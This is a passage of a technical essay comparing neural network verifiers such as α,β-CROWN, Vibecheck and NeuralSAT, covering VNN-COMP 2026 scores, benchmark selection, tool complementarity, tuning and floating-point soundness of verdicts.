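Adding up the scores for the six image benchmarks gives a ranking specific to local robustness. A dash means the tool solved nothing or didn't enter.

| Tool | cifar100 | tinyimagenet | cora | vit | vggnet16 | Certified training | Sum | Overall place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 100.0 | 99.4 | 100.0 | 61.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 560.9 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 98.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 55.5 | 88.9 | 86.8 | 530.0 | 2 |
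| NeuralSAT | 85.6 | 76.4 | 99.3 | 31.5 | 83.3 | 52.6 | 428.7 | 4 |
| PyRAT | 74.4 | 61.8 | 98.7 | 35.0 | 83.3 | 42.1 | 395.3 | 3 |
| Bright | 76.2 | 78.7 | 98.0 | – | – | – | 252.9 | 7 |
| NNV | 65.6 | 50.6 | 68.4 | – | – | 7.9 | 192.5 | 5 |
| SuperSimple | 20.6 | 19.7 | 96.7 | – | – | 28.9 | 165.9 | 9 |
| n2v | 20.0 | 19.7 | 95.4 | 10.0 | – | 10.5 | 155.6 | 8 |
| ACT | 30.6 | – | 3.9 | 100.0 | – | – | 134.5 | 10 |
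| CORA | – | – | 92.1 | – | – | – | 92.1 | 6 |
| nnenum | – | – | 14.5 | – | – | – | 14.5 | 11 |

The top two keep their places, but NeuralSAT overtakes PyRAT. Bright rises from seventh to fifth, and CORA falls from sixth to tenth. CORA entered cifar100, tinyimagenet and the certified-training benchmark but solved none of their instances.

A tool scores zero on any benchmark it skips, and Bright entered only cifar100, tinyimagenet and cora, so its total score understates how well it performs on the networks it supports. On those three benchmarks it scored 252.9, compared with 261.3 for NeuralSAT and 234.9 for PyRAT. Bright may therefore be a stronger candidate for an ordinary convolutional or residual classifier than either ranking suggests.

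Whether NeuralSAT or PyRAT ranks higher depends on which benchmarks count as robustness. If the seven benchmarks in the second row of the grouping table are included, PyRAT leads 945.4 to 914.0. PyRAT's lead comes from safenlp, a benchmark of sentence classifiers on which errors reduced NeuralSAT's score to 0. Without safenlp, NeuralSAT leads 914.0 to 848.5.

ACT's result on vit calls for some caution. It received credit for proving all 200 instances, although it solved only 49 of 200 on cifar100 and none on tinyimagenet. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed vit, had removed the images for which an attack found an adversarial example, and it warns that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose unsound tools. ACT's proofs may still be correct. Leaving out its result and recalculating the vit scores does not change the order of the top four tools.

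A high score can also come mainly from counterexamples, which matters to anyone measuring certified accuracy because only proofs count towards it. On cora, α,β-CROWN solved 152 instances, 127 with counterexamples and 25 with proofs. SuperSimple, which never branches, scored 96.7 on the same benchmark.

The six benchmarks contain 858 instances. α,β-CROWN proved 459 of them, Vibecheck 438, NeuralSAT 322 and PyRAT 278. ACT received credit for 237, including 200 on vit. Bright received credit for 216 and NNV for 173, though some of NNV's may be results from its conformal mode and not proofs. SuperSimple's only proofs were on cora, so its seventh place on image classifiers mostly reflects how well a simple attack works.

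The weights are also uneven within the group. The vggnet16 benchmark has just 18 instances, so Vibecheck lost 11.1 points by failing to solve two of them, as many as it would have lost by failing to solve 22 vit instances. Some vggnet16 instances change a single pixel, while others change all 150,528 input values. A user whose perturbations always cover the whole image may want to give this benchmark less weight.

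### Who proposes and selects the benchmarks

Developers of competing tools proposed at least 13 of the 24 regular benchmarks in 2026. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven, one of them jointly with researchers at Northeastern University. Stanley Bak's group at Stony Brook University, which develops Vibecheck and nnenum, proposed three. The NeuralSAT and CORA teams proposed one each, as did Konstantin Kaulen, who wrote SuperSimple and helps organise the competition.

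All six image benchmarks above came from tool developers, and three of them (cifar100, tinyimagenet and vit) came from the α,β-CROWN team. α,β-CROWN might therefore win because its own developers supplied many of the benchmarks it is tested on.

The scores don't support that explanation. α,β-CROWN scored 100 on all 17 benchmarks that other people proposed or that have no named proposer. It lost points only on its own team's seven benchmarks, where Vibecheck beat it by 646.1 to 643.9. CORA came only eighth on the benchmark its developers had proposed.

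Authorship can still influence which problems the competition includes, because research teams tend to propose problems they are already working on. The α,β-CROWN team based vit on its work on general nonlinear functions and says it wants to encourage methods for transformers. The team's lsnc_relu benchmark concerns the stability of neural controllers. In 2025, lsnc_relu was in the extended track, and α,β-CROWN was the only tool with any results on it. A year later it was in the regular track, where α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 instances, PyRAT solved eight, and NeuralSAT had no results. A benchmark like this can move a general-purpose tool down the ranking even if the tool's performance on image classifiers hasn't changed.

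A benchmark needs support from half of the participants to enter the regular track, which limits any single team's influence over the selection. But people who only use verifiers cannot vote, and the competitors who do vote have an interest in benchmarks that their tools can handle.

### How filtering changes the results

The α,β-CROWN team made the cifar100 and tinyimagenet benchmarks harder by removing images that plain CROWN could verify. It kept a small share of images with adversarial examples, around 18% on cifar100, so that the benchmarks could expose unsound tools. For vit, it removed both the images that were easy to verify and those on which an attack succeeded.

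This kind of filtering makes sense for a competition because easy instances don't distinguish the tools, but it also makes the differences look larger than they would be on a complete test set. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 images. CROWN proves 700 of them robust, and a simple attack finds counterexamples for 200. The benchmark uses the remaining 100, of which tool A solves 80 and tool B solves 60. A then scores 100 and B scores 75. If both tools also solve the 900 easy images, A solves 98% of the full test set and B solves 96%.

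The filter may also hide weaknesses. A tool with loose bounds could fail on many of the 700 images that CROWN can prove robust, but the benchmark leaves those images out. The reported score is therefore weak evidence of the share of an ordinary test set that such a tool could settle.

The certified-training benchmark depends even more directly on one tool, α,β-CROWN. Kaulen ran it on all 10,000 test images for each of six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. For each network, he then chose ten images based on how long the tool had taken: two that took at most 10 seconds, two that took 10 to 100 seconds, three that took 100 to 1,000 seconds, and three on which it ran out of time.

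That gives 60 instances, including 18 that α,β-CROWN had failed to settle. Kaulen wanted to measure progress on hard and practically relevant problems, and other tools could do better than α,β-CROWN on those 18. But the selection depends on which instances are easy or hard for α,β-CROWN. The ranking might be different if the running times of a tool with different strengths determined the sample. In the competition, α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the 60 instances, Vibecheck 33 and NeuralSAT 20.

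### Tuning, time limits and hardware

Teams may choose different settings for each benchmark. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) set the deadline for new benchmarks on 8 May, the vote on 29 May and the deadline for final tool scripts on 30 June. That schedule gave teams about a month after the vote to adapt their tools, which they eventually submitted by mid-July.

A user who runs a tool with its default settings may get worse results than the ranking suggests, because teams can tune their tools to the competition's networks. NNV's developers, for example, say they adapt their approach to each benchmark. In 2025, teams had to fix their settings before the organisers released the final test instances, which made it hard to tune a tool to particular images but still allowed tuning to the networks. The organisers list reducing tuning as a goal for future competitions.

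The time limits are shorter than in many robustness studies. They average 30 seconds per instance on cora, 100 seconds on cifar100, tinyimagenet and vit, and 360 seconds on the certified-training benchmark. CORA's developers chose a short limit to encourage fast verification.

Short time limits favour fast tools. On one tinyimagenet instance, Vibecheck found a proof in 23.5 seconds, α,β-CROWN in 36.7 and NeuralSAT in 97.0, while PyRAT and Bright had no result within the 100-second limit. With ten minutes per image, either might have solved it, so a user with that much time cannot tell from the ranking how far the slower tools would catch up.

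The choice of machine also matters. PyRAT ran on the CPU machine in 2025 and on a GPU machine in 2026, and its share on the sixteen common benchmarks rose from 76.8% to 89.2%. Faster hardware may explain part of that rise, though its developers also changed the tool. There is no ranking of all the tools running on a CPU, so the results don't help someone without a GPU much.

The competition also starts each tool separately for every instance. This has little effect on the ranking because the organisers compensate for start-up time. But α,β-CROWN took 5.6 seconds to start in 2026, so a user who restarted it for each of 10,000 test images would spend more than 15 hours on start-up alone. It is better to load the network once and run many queries. The organisers have proposed a batch-processing mode for future competitions.

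### Tools that did not enter

A ranking gives no information about tools that are absent from it. Marabou did not compete in 2025 or 2026, although its developers proposed the dist_shift benchmark, which is still in the regular track. Neither Kaulen and colleagues nor Ladner and colleagues explain why. pyNeVer and the mixed-integer verifier by Tjeng and colleagues are also missing from both years. In 2025, an eighth team submitted a tool but withdrew during the evaluation.

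Marabou's absence is therefore no evidence that it is worse than the tools in the table. But a paper cannot cite a recent rank to justify choosing Marabou, and a result from an earlier year would apply to older versions of all the tools.

A user can fill this gap by running the missing tool on the published benchmarks. In 2026 the organisers released their evaluation platform, which runs on a local server in a Docker container, a self-contained software environment. For local robustness, cifar100 and cora would be a reasonable start, since they cover residual and fully connected classifiers. For a fair comparison, the user would also need to rerun a leading tool on the same machine, because the published times come from Amazon's hardware.

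## Whether one top-ranked tool is enough

The winner of a competition can fail on instances that a lower-ranked tool solves. Two tools that each solve 80 of 100 instances earn the same points, whether they solve the same 80 or together solve all 100. Anyone who wants as many verdicts as possible therefore needs to know how much the tools' solved instances overlap.

### A comparison of eight verifiers

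The main study of this question is a chapter of König's 2025 doctoral thesis at Leiden University, *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*. König and colleagues published a version of the chapter in the Journal of Machine Learning Research in 2024. The chapter compares eight complete verifiers on 79 image classifiers from the verification literature, 41 for MNIST and 38 for CIFAR-10, with 100 images per classifier. The main experiment uses ε = 0.012.

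Every tool ran with its default settings, as most users would run it. The time limit was one hour per query. The five CPU tools each had a single core and 3 GB of memory, and the three GPU tools ran on graphics cards with 11 GB of memory. The experiments took about 16 CPU-years and one GPU-year.

The table shows how many of the 2,500 instances per dataset each tool solved on ReLU networks without max pooling. Of the tools not yet described, BaDNB, MN-BaB and BaBSB use branch and bound, while VeriNet and Neurify compute bounds as functions of the input.

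| Tool | Hardware | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | GPU | 2,247 | 1,828 |
| MN-BaB | GPU | 2,103 | 1,639 |
| BaDNB | GPU | 1,188 | 2,332 |
| VeriNet | CPU | 1,799 | 841 |
| nnenum | CPU | 1,754 | 76 |
| Marabou | CPU | 1,001 | 400 |
| Neurify | CPU | 871 | 915 |
| BaBSB | CPU | 358 | 307 |

α,β-CROWN solved the most on MNIST and BaDNB the most on CIFAR-10. König concludes that the leading verifiers complement one another and that no single algorithm represents the state of the art. The tools date from around the 2021 and 2022 competitions, and α,β-CROWN has since gained new cuts and clipping, so the counts are history and don't describe the current versions.

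### Measuring what a tool adds

König uses two statistics to measure how much each tool contributes. Let s(V) be the number of instances that at least one tool in the set V solves. The marginal contribution of a tool v is

s(V) − s(V without v),

which is the number of instances that only v solves. The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, looks at every order in which the tools could join the set. It is the average number of new instances that v adds when it joins.

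For this kind of score there is a shortcut. Each solved instance is worth one point, and the tools that solve it share the point equally, because each is equally likely to join before the others. Take ten instances and three tools:

| Tool | Instances solved | Number solved | Marginal contribution | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 to 7 | 7 | 1 | 3.83 |
| B | 1 to 6 | 6 | 0 | 2.83 |
| C | 1, 8 and 9 | 3 | 2 | 2.33 |

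All three tools solve instance 1, so each gets a third of a point for it. A and B split the points for instances 2 to 6, A gets the whole point for instance 7, and C gets one point each for instances 8 and 9. The Shapley values add up to 9, the number of instances that at least one of the tools solves.

Tool C has the lowest count and the lowest Shapley value, but it is the best partner for A because A and C together solve nine instances, while A and B solve seven. Marginal contribution can also mislead. If A did not solve instance 7, A and B would each have a marginal contribution of 0, even though removing both would lose five instances. A user who already has one tool needs a simpler number, the number of instances a second tool would add.

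König's values for the three GPU tools are enough to calculate how many instances any two of them solved between them. All three together solved 2,308 MNIST instances, and BaDNB's marginal contribution was 8, so α,β-CROWN and MN-BaB solved 2,300 between them. The same subtraction gives the totals for the other pairs.

| Tools | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN alone | 2,247 | 1,828 |
| α,β-CROWN and MN-BaB | 2,300 | 2,114 |
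| α,β-CROWN and BaDNB | 2,290 | 2,344 |
| MN-BaB and BaDNB | 2,308 | 2,357 |
| All three | 2,308 | 2,364 |

On MNIST, α,β-CROWN solved the most instances and had the highest Shapley value, but its marginal contribution was 0 because at least one of the other two tools also solved each of those instances. On CIFAR-10, BaDNB solved 516 instances that α,β-CROWN did not, and missed only 12 that α,β-CROWN solved.

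König also tested pairs of CPU tools, giving each tool half an hour so that a pair had the same total time as a single tool. VeriNet and nnenum together solved 1,817 MNIST instances, 18 (1%) more than VeriNet alone. On CIFAR-10, Neurify and VeriNet together solved 963, 48 (5%) more than Neurify alone.

### Where the differences came from

Many of the failures came from technical problems rather than the difficulty of the search. BaDNB failed on many MNIST instances because it did not support the network's structure or had other technical problems. Neurify accepts only inputs with two or four dimensions. On CIFAR-10, α,β-CROWN and MN-BaB returned mostly undefined errors. Many of BaDNB's 516 extra instances therefore probably involved networks that α,β-CROWN could not process. A user would notice such a problem on the first trial run and might be able to fix it by exporting the network differently.

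The CIFAR-10 results were also mostly counterexamples, with proofs for only 102 of the 2,364 instances that the GPU tools settled. BaDNB's lead there is therefore weak evidence about which tool would give the highest certified accuracy, although BaDNB also proved more instances in a separate analysis with shorter time limits (86, against 61 for α,β-CROWN).

The ranking of tools also changed with the perturbation radius. König repeated the experiment with nine radii from 0.004 to 0.04. On MNIST, Marabou was well behind most of the other CPU tools at small radii but matched or beat some of them at large ones. Over all nine radii, it solved 784 MNIST instances that no other CPU tool solved, the largest marginal contribution in that group. The tool that does best in a trial at one radius may therefore be the wrong choice at another.

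König then analysed the results of VNN-COMP 2022 and found much less variety among GPU tools. In each of the three benchmark groups, only α,β-CROWN had a positive marginal contribution. König attributes the difference mostly to the size and diversity of the test set, which had only 17 networks for local robustness. Another possible explanation is that developers could tune their tools and fix errors in advance that would stop an ordinary user.

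On convolutional and residual networks in 2022, the CPU tool Marabou solved 36 instances that no other tool solved, although it solved only 122 in total, compared with 312 for α,β-CROWN.

### The overlap in 2026

In 2026, α,β-CROWN left 190 of the 858 instances in the six image benchmarks unsolved. The totals published by Ladner and colleagues let us bound how many of these another tool solved. On tinyimagenet, for example, Vibecheck found 39 counterexamples and α,β-CROWN found 38, so Vibecheck found at least one that α,β-CROWN missed.

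| Benchmark | Instances | Missed by α,β-CROWN | Of these, solved by another tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| cifar100 | 200 | 40 | 0 to 40 |
| tinyimagenet | 200 | 23 | 1 to 23 |
| cora | 180 | 28 | 0 to 28 |
| vit | 200 | 77 | 77, all credited to ACT |
| vggnet16 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Certified training | 60 | 22 | 1 to 5 |

If its reported results are correct, ACT is the best partner for α,β-CROWN because it adds 77 proofs on vit. That benchmark is poor at exposing unsound tools, so a user should confirm the proofs before relying on them. Without ACT, a user can be sure from the table of only two additional results, both counterexamples found by Vibecheck. These would reduce the undecided share but not raise certified accuracy.

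The count below covers individual results for 41 of the 60 instances in the certified-training benchmark (instances 9 to 49).

| Tools | Solved out of 41 |
|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 23 |
| Vibecheck | 20 |
| NeuralSAT | 13 |
| α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck | 24 |
| α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT | 23 |
| Vibecheck and NeuralSAT | 22 |
| All thirteen tools | 24 |

α,β-CROWN missed 18 of the 41 instances. Vibecheck solved one of those, and no tool solved the other 17. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck together therefore solved everything that any tool solved. NeuralSAT added nothing to α,β-CROWN but two instances to Vibecheck. Outside these 41 instances α,β-CROWN missed only four more, which gives the upper limit of five in the earlier table.

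A user whose main tool ranks lower has more to gain from adding a second one. Across the six benchmarks, α,β-CROWN would add at least 22 solved instances to Vibecheck's results and at least 146 to NeuralSAT's. For a user who already runs α,β-CROWN, a second tool would add no solved instances on dist_shift, malbeware, relusplitter and safenlp, because α,β-CROWN solved all 1,422 instances of those benchmarks.

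The known gains from adding a tool to α,β-CROWN are much smaller in 2026 than in König's experiment. But the wide ranges for cifar100 and cora mean the actual gains could be larger, and developers again chose the settings used in the competition. Only a new experiment with default settings and a broad set of networks could show whether current tools still complement each other as much as the older ones did.

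### Settings as part of the choice

According to König, most verifiers have dozens of settings, and the solvers they call have many more. Four choices deserve attention first:

| Setting | What it controls | A reasonable start |
|---|---|---|
| Branching rule | Which neuron or input the tool splits | Neurons for images, inputs for small controllers |
| Batch size | How many branches the GPU processes at once | The largest batch that fits in memory |
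| Bounding method | How tight each bound is and how long it takes | Plain CROWN for easy queries, optimised slopes and cuts for the rest |
| Solver use | Whether a linear or mixed-integer solver takes over part of the work | Small networks or few unstable neurons |

Changing a single setting can make a large difference, as switching from BaBSR to FSB did for β-CROWN. Batch size often needs adjusting when the network changes. In 2026, Agate's developer tuned for particular benchmarks only by reducing the batch size for large models.

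Instance 27 of the certified-training benchmark suggests how much a verifier's results can vary between runs. If the instances are listed in order of difficulty, as they appear to be, α,β-CROWN timed out on this one in its standard configuration when Konstantin Kaulen built the benchmark. In the competition, it found a counterexample in 11.8 seconds. The improvement may be due to the developers' settings, different hardware or a luckier starting point for the attack.

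Automated configuration replaces manual tuning with a program that runs the verifier with many combinations of settings on a set of training queries and keeps the combination that performs best. A 2026 study by Kaulen and Hoos applies this to α,β-CROWN. Ladner and colleagues cite the study on how complex leading verifiers are to configure, but do not quote a speed-up.

A verifier whose settings keep it sound cannot prove a false claim, so its proofs are valid even if it was tuned on the same queries that a paper reports. Running-time comparisons, however, are unfair if researchers tuned only their preferred tool on those queries.

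NeuralSAT's developers say that it needs no tuning, citing as evidence that they ran it on the competition benchmarks without any. Users of α,β-CROWN often start from settings for a particular benchmark, as in the MathWorks example. α,β-CROWN's developers recommend their competition version only for reproducing the competition results.

In 2026, NeuralSAT solved 522 of the 858 image instances and α,β-CROWN solved 668. The tools differ in search method as well as tuning, so the gap of 146 can't be attributed to tuning alone. A user with little time for configuration could run both on the same 20 or 30 queries, with NeuralSAT as supplied and α,β-CROWN configured for the most similar published benchmark. The comparison would then take into account the work needed to set up each tool.

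### Choosing a tool for each network or each query

A user could try to predict which tool will succeed on each query and run only that tool. This is called per-instance selection. It needs a model that estimates each tool's running time from features of the network and the input, such as the number of unstable neurons. König proposes such models as future work and knew of no research on suitable features when writing the chapter, so the study reports no speed-up from selection.

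König's results give an upper limit on the benefit of choosing a tool for each instance. With the three GPU tools, a perfect selector would solve every instance that at least one of them solves, which is 4,672 instances across MNIST and CIFAR-10. α,β-CROWN alone solved 4,075 of these, or 87%. Using α,β-CROWN for MNIST and BaDNB for CIFAR-10 would have solved 4,579, or 98%.

Picking the best tool for each query could therefore have solved at most 93 more instances than picking one tool for each dataset. The choices for each dataset were made with hindsight, but users could learn much of the same from a short trial on their own network. Such a trial is also far easier to set up than a model that predicts running times.

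### Running the tools in sequence

The fastest methods should run on all the queries, and the slower ones only on what remains. After removing misclassified inputs, the user runs an adversarial attack, then fast bounds such as CROWN, then the main complete verifier. A second verifier gets only the queries still undecided. The numbers below are invented to show how the running time adds up for 1,000 images.

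| Step | Images at start | Settled | Limit per image | Maximum time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check the predicted class | 1,000 | 100 misclassified | – | Negligible |
| Adversarial attack | 900 | 200 counterexamples | 2 s | 0.5 h |
| Fast bounds | 700 | 450 proofs | 1 s | 0.2 h |
| Main complete verifier | 250 | 190 | 100 s | 6.9 h |
| Second complete verifier | 60 | 6 | 100 s | 1.7 h |

In this example, the first three steps settle three quarters of the images in less than an hour. Kaulen and colleagues used a similar order in their study of training methods. They started with interval bounds, then used CROWN-IBP, which combines interval and CROWN bounds, and then full CROWN, running each slower method only on images the previous one had not settled. At the end, they ran α,β-CROWN only on selected networks.

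Some complete verifiers already include an attack, but running a second one for a few seconds can still help. On the certified-training benchmark, Vibecheck solved one instance that α,β-CROWN missed, instance 39. Vibecheck found a counterexample in 4.2 seconds, while SuperSimple's attack also failed. A short run of a second tool on every undecided image might therefore catch such cases before a long search begins.

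The second verifier should ideally use a different method and different software. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both compute bounds with auto_LiRPA, so a layer that causes an error in one may also cause an error in the other. Recent evidence most strongly supports pairing α,β-CROWN with Vibecheck, although many of their methods are similar. For small ReLU networks at larger radii, König's older results favour trying Marabou, which is based on the simplex method.

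If one tool reports a proof and the other a counterexample, the user has found an error, not an extra result.

### When a second tool is not worth its cost

In the invented example, the second verifier runs for up to 6,000 seconds on 60 undecided images and settles six. That is up to 1,000 seconds per new verdict, compared with at most about 130 for the main verifier. The user could instead use the 6,000 seconds to double the main verifier's time limit for the same 60 images. Trying both options on 20 of them would show which settles more. If neither settles any, there is little reason to continue with the other 40.

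The price of the hardware also matters. König compared two Amazon machines, one without a GPU at $0.0464 per hour and one with a GPU at $2.176, about 47 times as much. The GPU tools were still the most cost-efficient in many cases when König cut their time limits by that factor, to about 77 seconds. But Marabou, which runs on the CPU, had the largest marginal contribution of all eight tools on MNIST over the nine radii. A slow CPU tool can therefore be an economical second choice, particularly if many queries can run in parallel.

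The share of undecided images limits what any second tool can achieve. The two CIFAR-10 networks in Ladner and colleagues' certified-training results at ε = 8/255 show when the effort could pay:

| Network | Certified accuracy | Undecided | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7 | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.49% to 36.83% |
| Wide CNN-7 | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.60% to 35.92% |

As at ε = 2/255, the ranges overlap, but here only slightly. With 10,000 test images per network, a second tool would separate the ranges if it found a total of 44 new proofs for CNN-7 or new counterexamples for Wide CNN-7, in any combination. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, running it on all 266 undecided images would take up to 74 hours. If the certified accuracies differed by five percentage points, no result on those images could change the networks' order.

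When the goal is to compare training methods, even the main verifier can often stop early. A second tool would have added little to the comparisons by Kaulen and colleagues, which used Pareto fronts, the sets of networks for which neither ordinary nor certified accuracy can improve without the other getting worse. On CIFAR-10, reducing α,β-CROWN's time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds left the fronts unchanged. At ε = 2/255, the shorter limit cut verification time from 1,311 to 208 hours for one training method and from 1,585 to 227 hours for another. On TinyImageNet, the limit had to be at least 250 seconds to give the same fronts.

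When a safety assessment has only a few queries, one undecided query can leave the whole assessment incomplete, and another hour of computing matters little by comparison. Installing the second tool and checking that it reads the network correctly may take more effort than running it.

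## Checking that the verdicts are correct

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a user who gets the verdict "unsat" usually has to trust the verifier. The verdict can be wrong because of a bug in the verifier, or because floating-point rounding moved a bound to the wrong side of zero. Even if it is correct for the network in the ONNX file, it may not hold for the deployed program, which may compute slightly different scores. Running a second verifier may reveal a bug but is less likely to reveal a rounding error. It can't reveal a difference from the deployed program, because both verifiers read the same file.

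### Rounding near a zero margin

Most networks run in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, which keeps about seven significant digits. The smallest 32-bit number above 1 is about 1.00000012, so a program that adds 0.00000004 to 1 gets exactly 1. Suppose that the margin at some input is the sum

1 + 4·10⁻⁸ + 4·10⁻⁸ − 1 − 5·10⁻⁸.

Its exact value is 3·10⁻⁸, so the network classifies the input correctly. A program that adds from left to right loses both small terms and gets −5·10⁻⁸, which changes the class. A program that adds the two small terms first gets 8·10⁻⁸ for their sum. Adding that sum to 1 gives 1.00000012 after rounding up, and the final result is about 7·10⁻⁸. Processors and software libraries add in different orders, so the same network file can classify the same image differently on two machines.

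Rounding can also produce a false proof. If the last term is 9·10⁻⁸ instead of 5·10⁻⁸, the exact margin is −1·10⁻⁸, but the second order of addition gives about 3·10⁻⁸. A verifier that computed its lower bound this way would return unsat for a property that does not hold.

The standard protection against rounding errors is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up. In the last example, 1 + 8·10⁻⁸ rounds down to 1 and the lower bound ends at −9·10⁻⁸, so the verifier leaves the query undecided instead of giving a wrong answer. Standard GPU libraries for matrix multiplication don't offer this kind of rounding, so the protection is hard to use in the fastest verifiers.

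Errors of this size matter only when a bound is very close to zero. But branch and bound stops working on a branch as soon as its bound turns positive, so a search with many thousands of branches may accept some whose bounds are barely above zero. The verdict is false only if the true margin in one of those branches is zero or less, which should be rare in a trained network.

### The verified model and the deployed one

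Careful rounding in the verifier keeps its verdict correct for exact arithmetic, but the deployed program also rounds, so the verdict may not hold for that program. In the first example, a verifier could cancel 1 and −1 and correctly find that the margin is 3·10⁻⁸, but a deployed program that adds from left to right would still choose the wrong class.

*No Soundness in the Real World*, by Szász and colleagues, is mainly about whether a verifier's proof holds for the deployed program. They call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds hold for the network in exact arithmetic, and practically sound if its bounds hold for the outputs the deployed program computes. They argue that theoretical soundness doesn't imply practical soundness, and that none of the leading verifiers they know of is practically sound. One can build networks for which a verifier's verdict is wrong for the deployed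 program. This limits what a proof guarantees for an ordinary trained network, but it isn't evidence that wrong verdicts are common for such networks.

The verified network can differ from its implementation in more than rounding. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that a verifier examines the ONNX translation of a network, not the original. Export errors can make the two differ, but even a careful exporter has no exact standard to follow. The ONNX documentation describes the convolution operator in one sentence, without a mathematical definition, and refers readers to NumPy, PyTorch or TensorFlow for some details of other operators. A working group has begun to define a version of ONNX for safety-related systems. Cordeiro and colleagues say researchers could close the gap by either verifying the actual program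 or showing that guarantees about the verified network extend to its implementation.

The network is also usually one part of a larger program. Suppose a camera application filters each photo before classifying it, and the verifier has proved robustness for a radius of ε on the filtered pixels. If the filter averages nearby pixels, a change of at most ε in the photo stays within ε. But if it sharpens the image by doubling each pixel and subtracting its neighbour, the same change can grow to 3ε, so the proof covers changes in the photo only up to ε/3.

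### How the organisers check a counterexample

Rounding also affects sat verdicts, although these come with an input that anyone can test. In 2025 the VNN-COMP organisers found inputs that violated the property on one kind of hardware but not on another. They therefore computed two sets of results, one allowing no tolerance when checking counterexamples and the other allowing a small one (Wu, 2025, *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, a message to the competition's mailing list). The rankings differed only in that NNV and nnenum swapped fifth and sixth place.

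With a tolerance on the input constraints, two contradictory verdicts can both count as correct. If a property holds on the stated box but fails just outside it, one tool can prove the property while another returns a counterexample that falls within the tolerance. Ladner and colleagues describe a stricter rule for 2026, under which the counterexample must satisfy the input constraints exactly. The organisers then run the network on it with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime on a CPU and compare the outputs with the specification.

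The organisers allow a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ on the outputs. A tool earns full points for a counterexample that needs this tolerance, but the organisers don't use that counterexample to penalise another tool that answered unsat.

| Input | Margin in the reference run | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the box | −0.002 | Correct; refutes any unsat verdict |
| Inside the box | 0.00005 | Full points; refutes nothing |
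| Inside the box | 0.002 | Incorrect |
| Outside the box by 0.00000002 | −0.002 | Incorrect |

Under the convention in the second row, two tools can still earn points for opposite answers. A user who measures robustness should think before copying that convention, because when the organisers ran the network, it classified the input in that row correctly.

The last row can result from ordinary rounding. The 32-bit number closest to 0.6 is about 0.60000002. If a query limits a pixel to at most 0.6 and a tool puts its counterexample on the upper edge of the box, the stored value may lie just outside. A tool can avoid this by choosing the next smaller 32-bit number.

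### The incorrect results of 2026

Ladner and colleagues publish a count of each tool's "Incorrect Results (or Missing CE)", where CE stands for counterexample. The count combines very different failures. A tool may have returned unsat when another tool found a valid counterexample, so its proof was false. Or it may have returned sat with an input that failed the check, or with no input at all. A false proof is much more serious for users, because they can detect a bad counterexample by running the network once.

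The table below covers the regular track. Its last column is based on the results for each benchmark and, where useful, for single instances.

| Tool | Count | Where | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks, including 661 on safenlp | Mostly bad counterexamples, by its developer's account |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on safenlp, 8 on soundnessbench | Unclear |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on safenlp, 4 on three others | Unclear |
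| SuperSimple | 14 | sat_relu | Probably bad counterexamples |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on dist_shift, 3 on acasxu | Bad counterexamples on acasxu; unclear on dist_shift |
| SobolBox | 2 | cgan | Unclear |
| CORA | 1 | sat_relu | Unclear |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | soundnessbench | Unclear |

The organisers list no incorrect results for Vibecheck, PyRAT, NNV, n2v or Bright.

Agate's developer attributes its alarming total to a last-minute bug in the code that writes counterexamples to a file. The results fit that explanation, since the organisers accepted none of Agate's counterexamples. The developer has since fixed the bug.

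ACT's errors matter because ACT received credit for 77 proofs on vit that α,β-CROWN could not find. On acasxu, all three errors concern properties that other tools proved, so ACT must have returned sat without a valid counterexample. On dist_shift, ACT proved all 64 properties that hold and found one of the eight counterexamples, so its seven errors are on the other seven instances. If ACT answered unsat there, it returned unsat for 71 of 72 instances, and its results on vit would look much less reliable. If it returned sat with invalid counterexamples, the errors are weak evidence about its proofs. The organisers publish each tool's result files, so anyone who plans to rely on ACT should check its answers on those seven instances.

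A count of zero is not a guarantee either, because a false proof still earns points if no tool refutes it.

### NeuralSAT's fall to fourth place

NeuralSAT came second in 2025 and fourth in 2026, although Kaulen and colleagues and Ladner and colleagues list the same version of its code. It dropped one place because of penalties on safenlp and soundnessbench, and another because Vibecheck, which did not compete in 2025, finished ahead of it.

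The penalties also explain NeuralSAT's decline on the sixteen benchmarks common to both years. Without the penalties, its share of the maximum score in 2026 would be about 90%, close to its share in 2025.

The same code must have done better in 2025 on at least one of the two benchmarks where it scored zero in 2026. With two zeros it would have lost 200 points, but it lost only about 170 in the whole competition that year. The new rule for counterexamples may explain the difference, because an attack often ends on the edge of the input box, where a tiny rounding error can put the input outside. The random instances may also have differed.

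The 2025 results don show how much strict checking harms NeuralSAT. It stayed second even when the organisers allowed no tolerance, but it was about 202 points ahead of PyRAT in that year's published ranking, so it could have lost all its points on two benchmarks and still come second.

The individual results don't show which kind of error NeuralSAT made either. Among safenlp instances 44 to 199, every instance on which NeuralSAT was penalized has a counterexample. NeuralSAT could have answered unsat on these instances, which would be a false proof, or returned a counterexample that failed the check. Someone considering NeuralSAT should find out which happened before treating the 94 errors as evidence that its proofs are unsound.

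### Benchmarks with known answers

A benchmark with known answers can expose a false proof even if no other tool finds the counterexample. VNN-COMP 2026 had two benchmarks designed to test correctness, sat_relu and soundnessbench.

Edoardo Manino built sat_relu from random instances of 3-SAT, the problem that Katz and colleagues used in their hardness proof. Each network has one hidden layer. Part of the network computes whether the formula is true, and the rest checks that every input value is exactly 0 or 1. A counterexample must give a first output of at least 1 and a second output that is not positive. Any input value strictly between 0 and 1 makes the second output positive.

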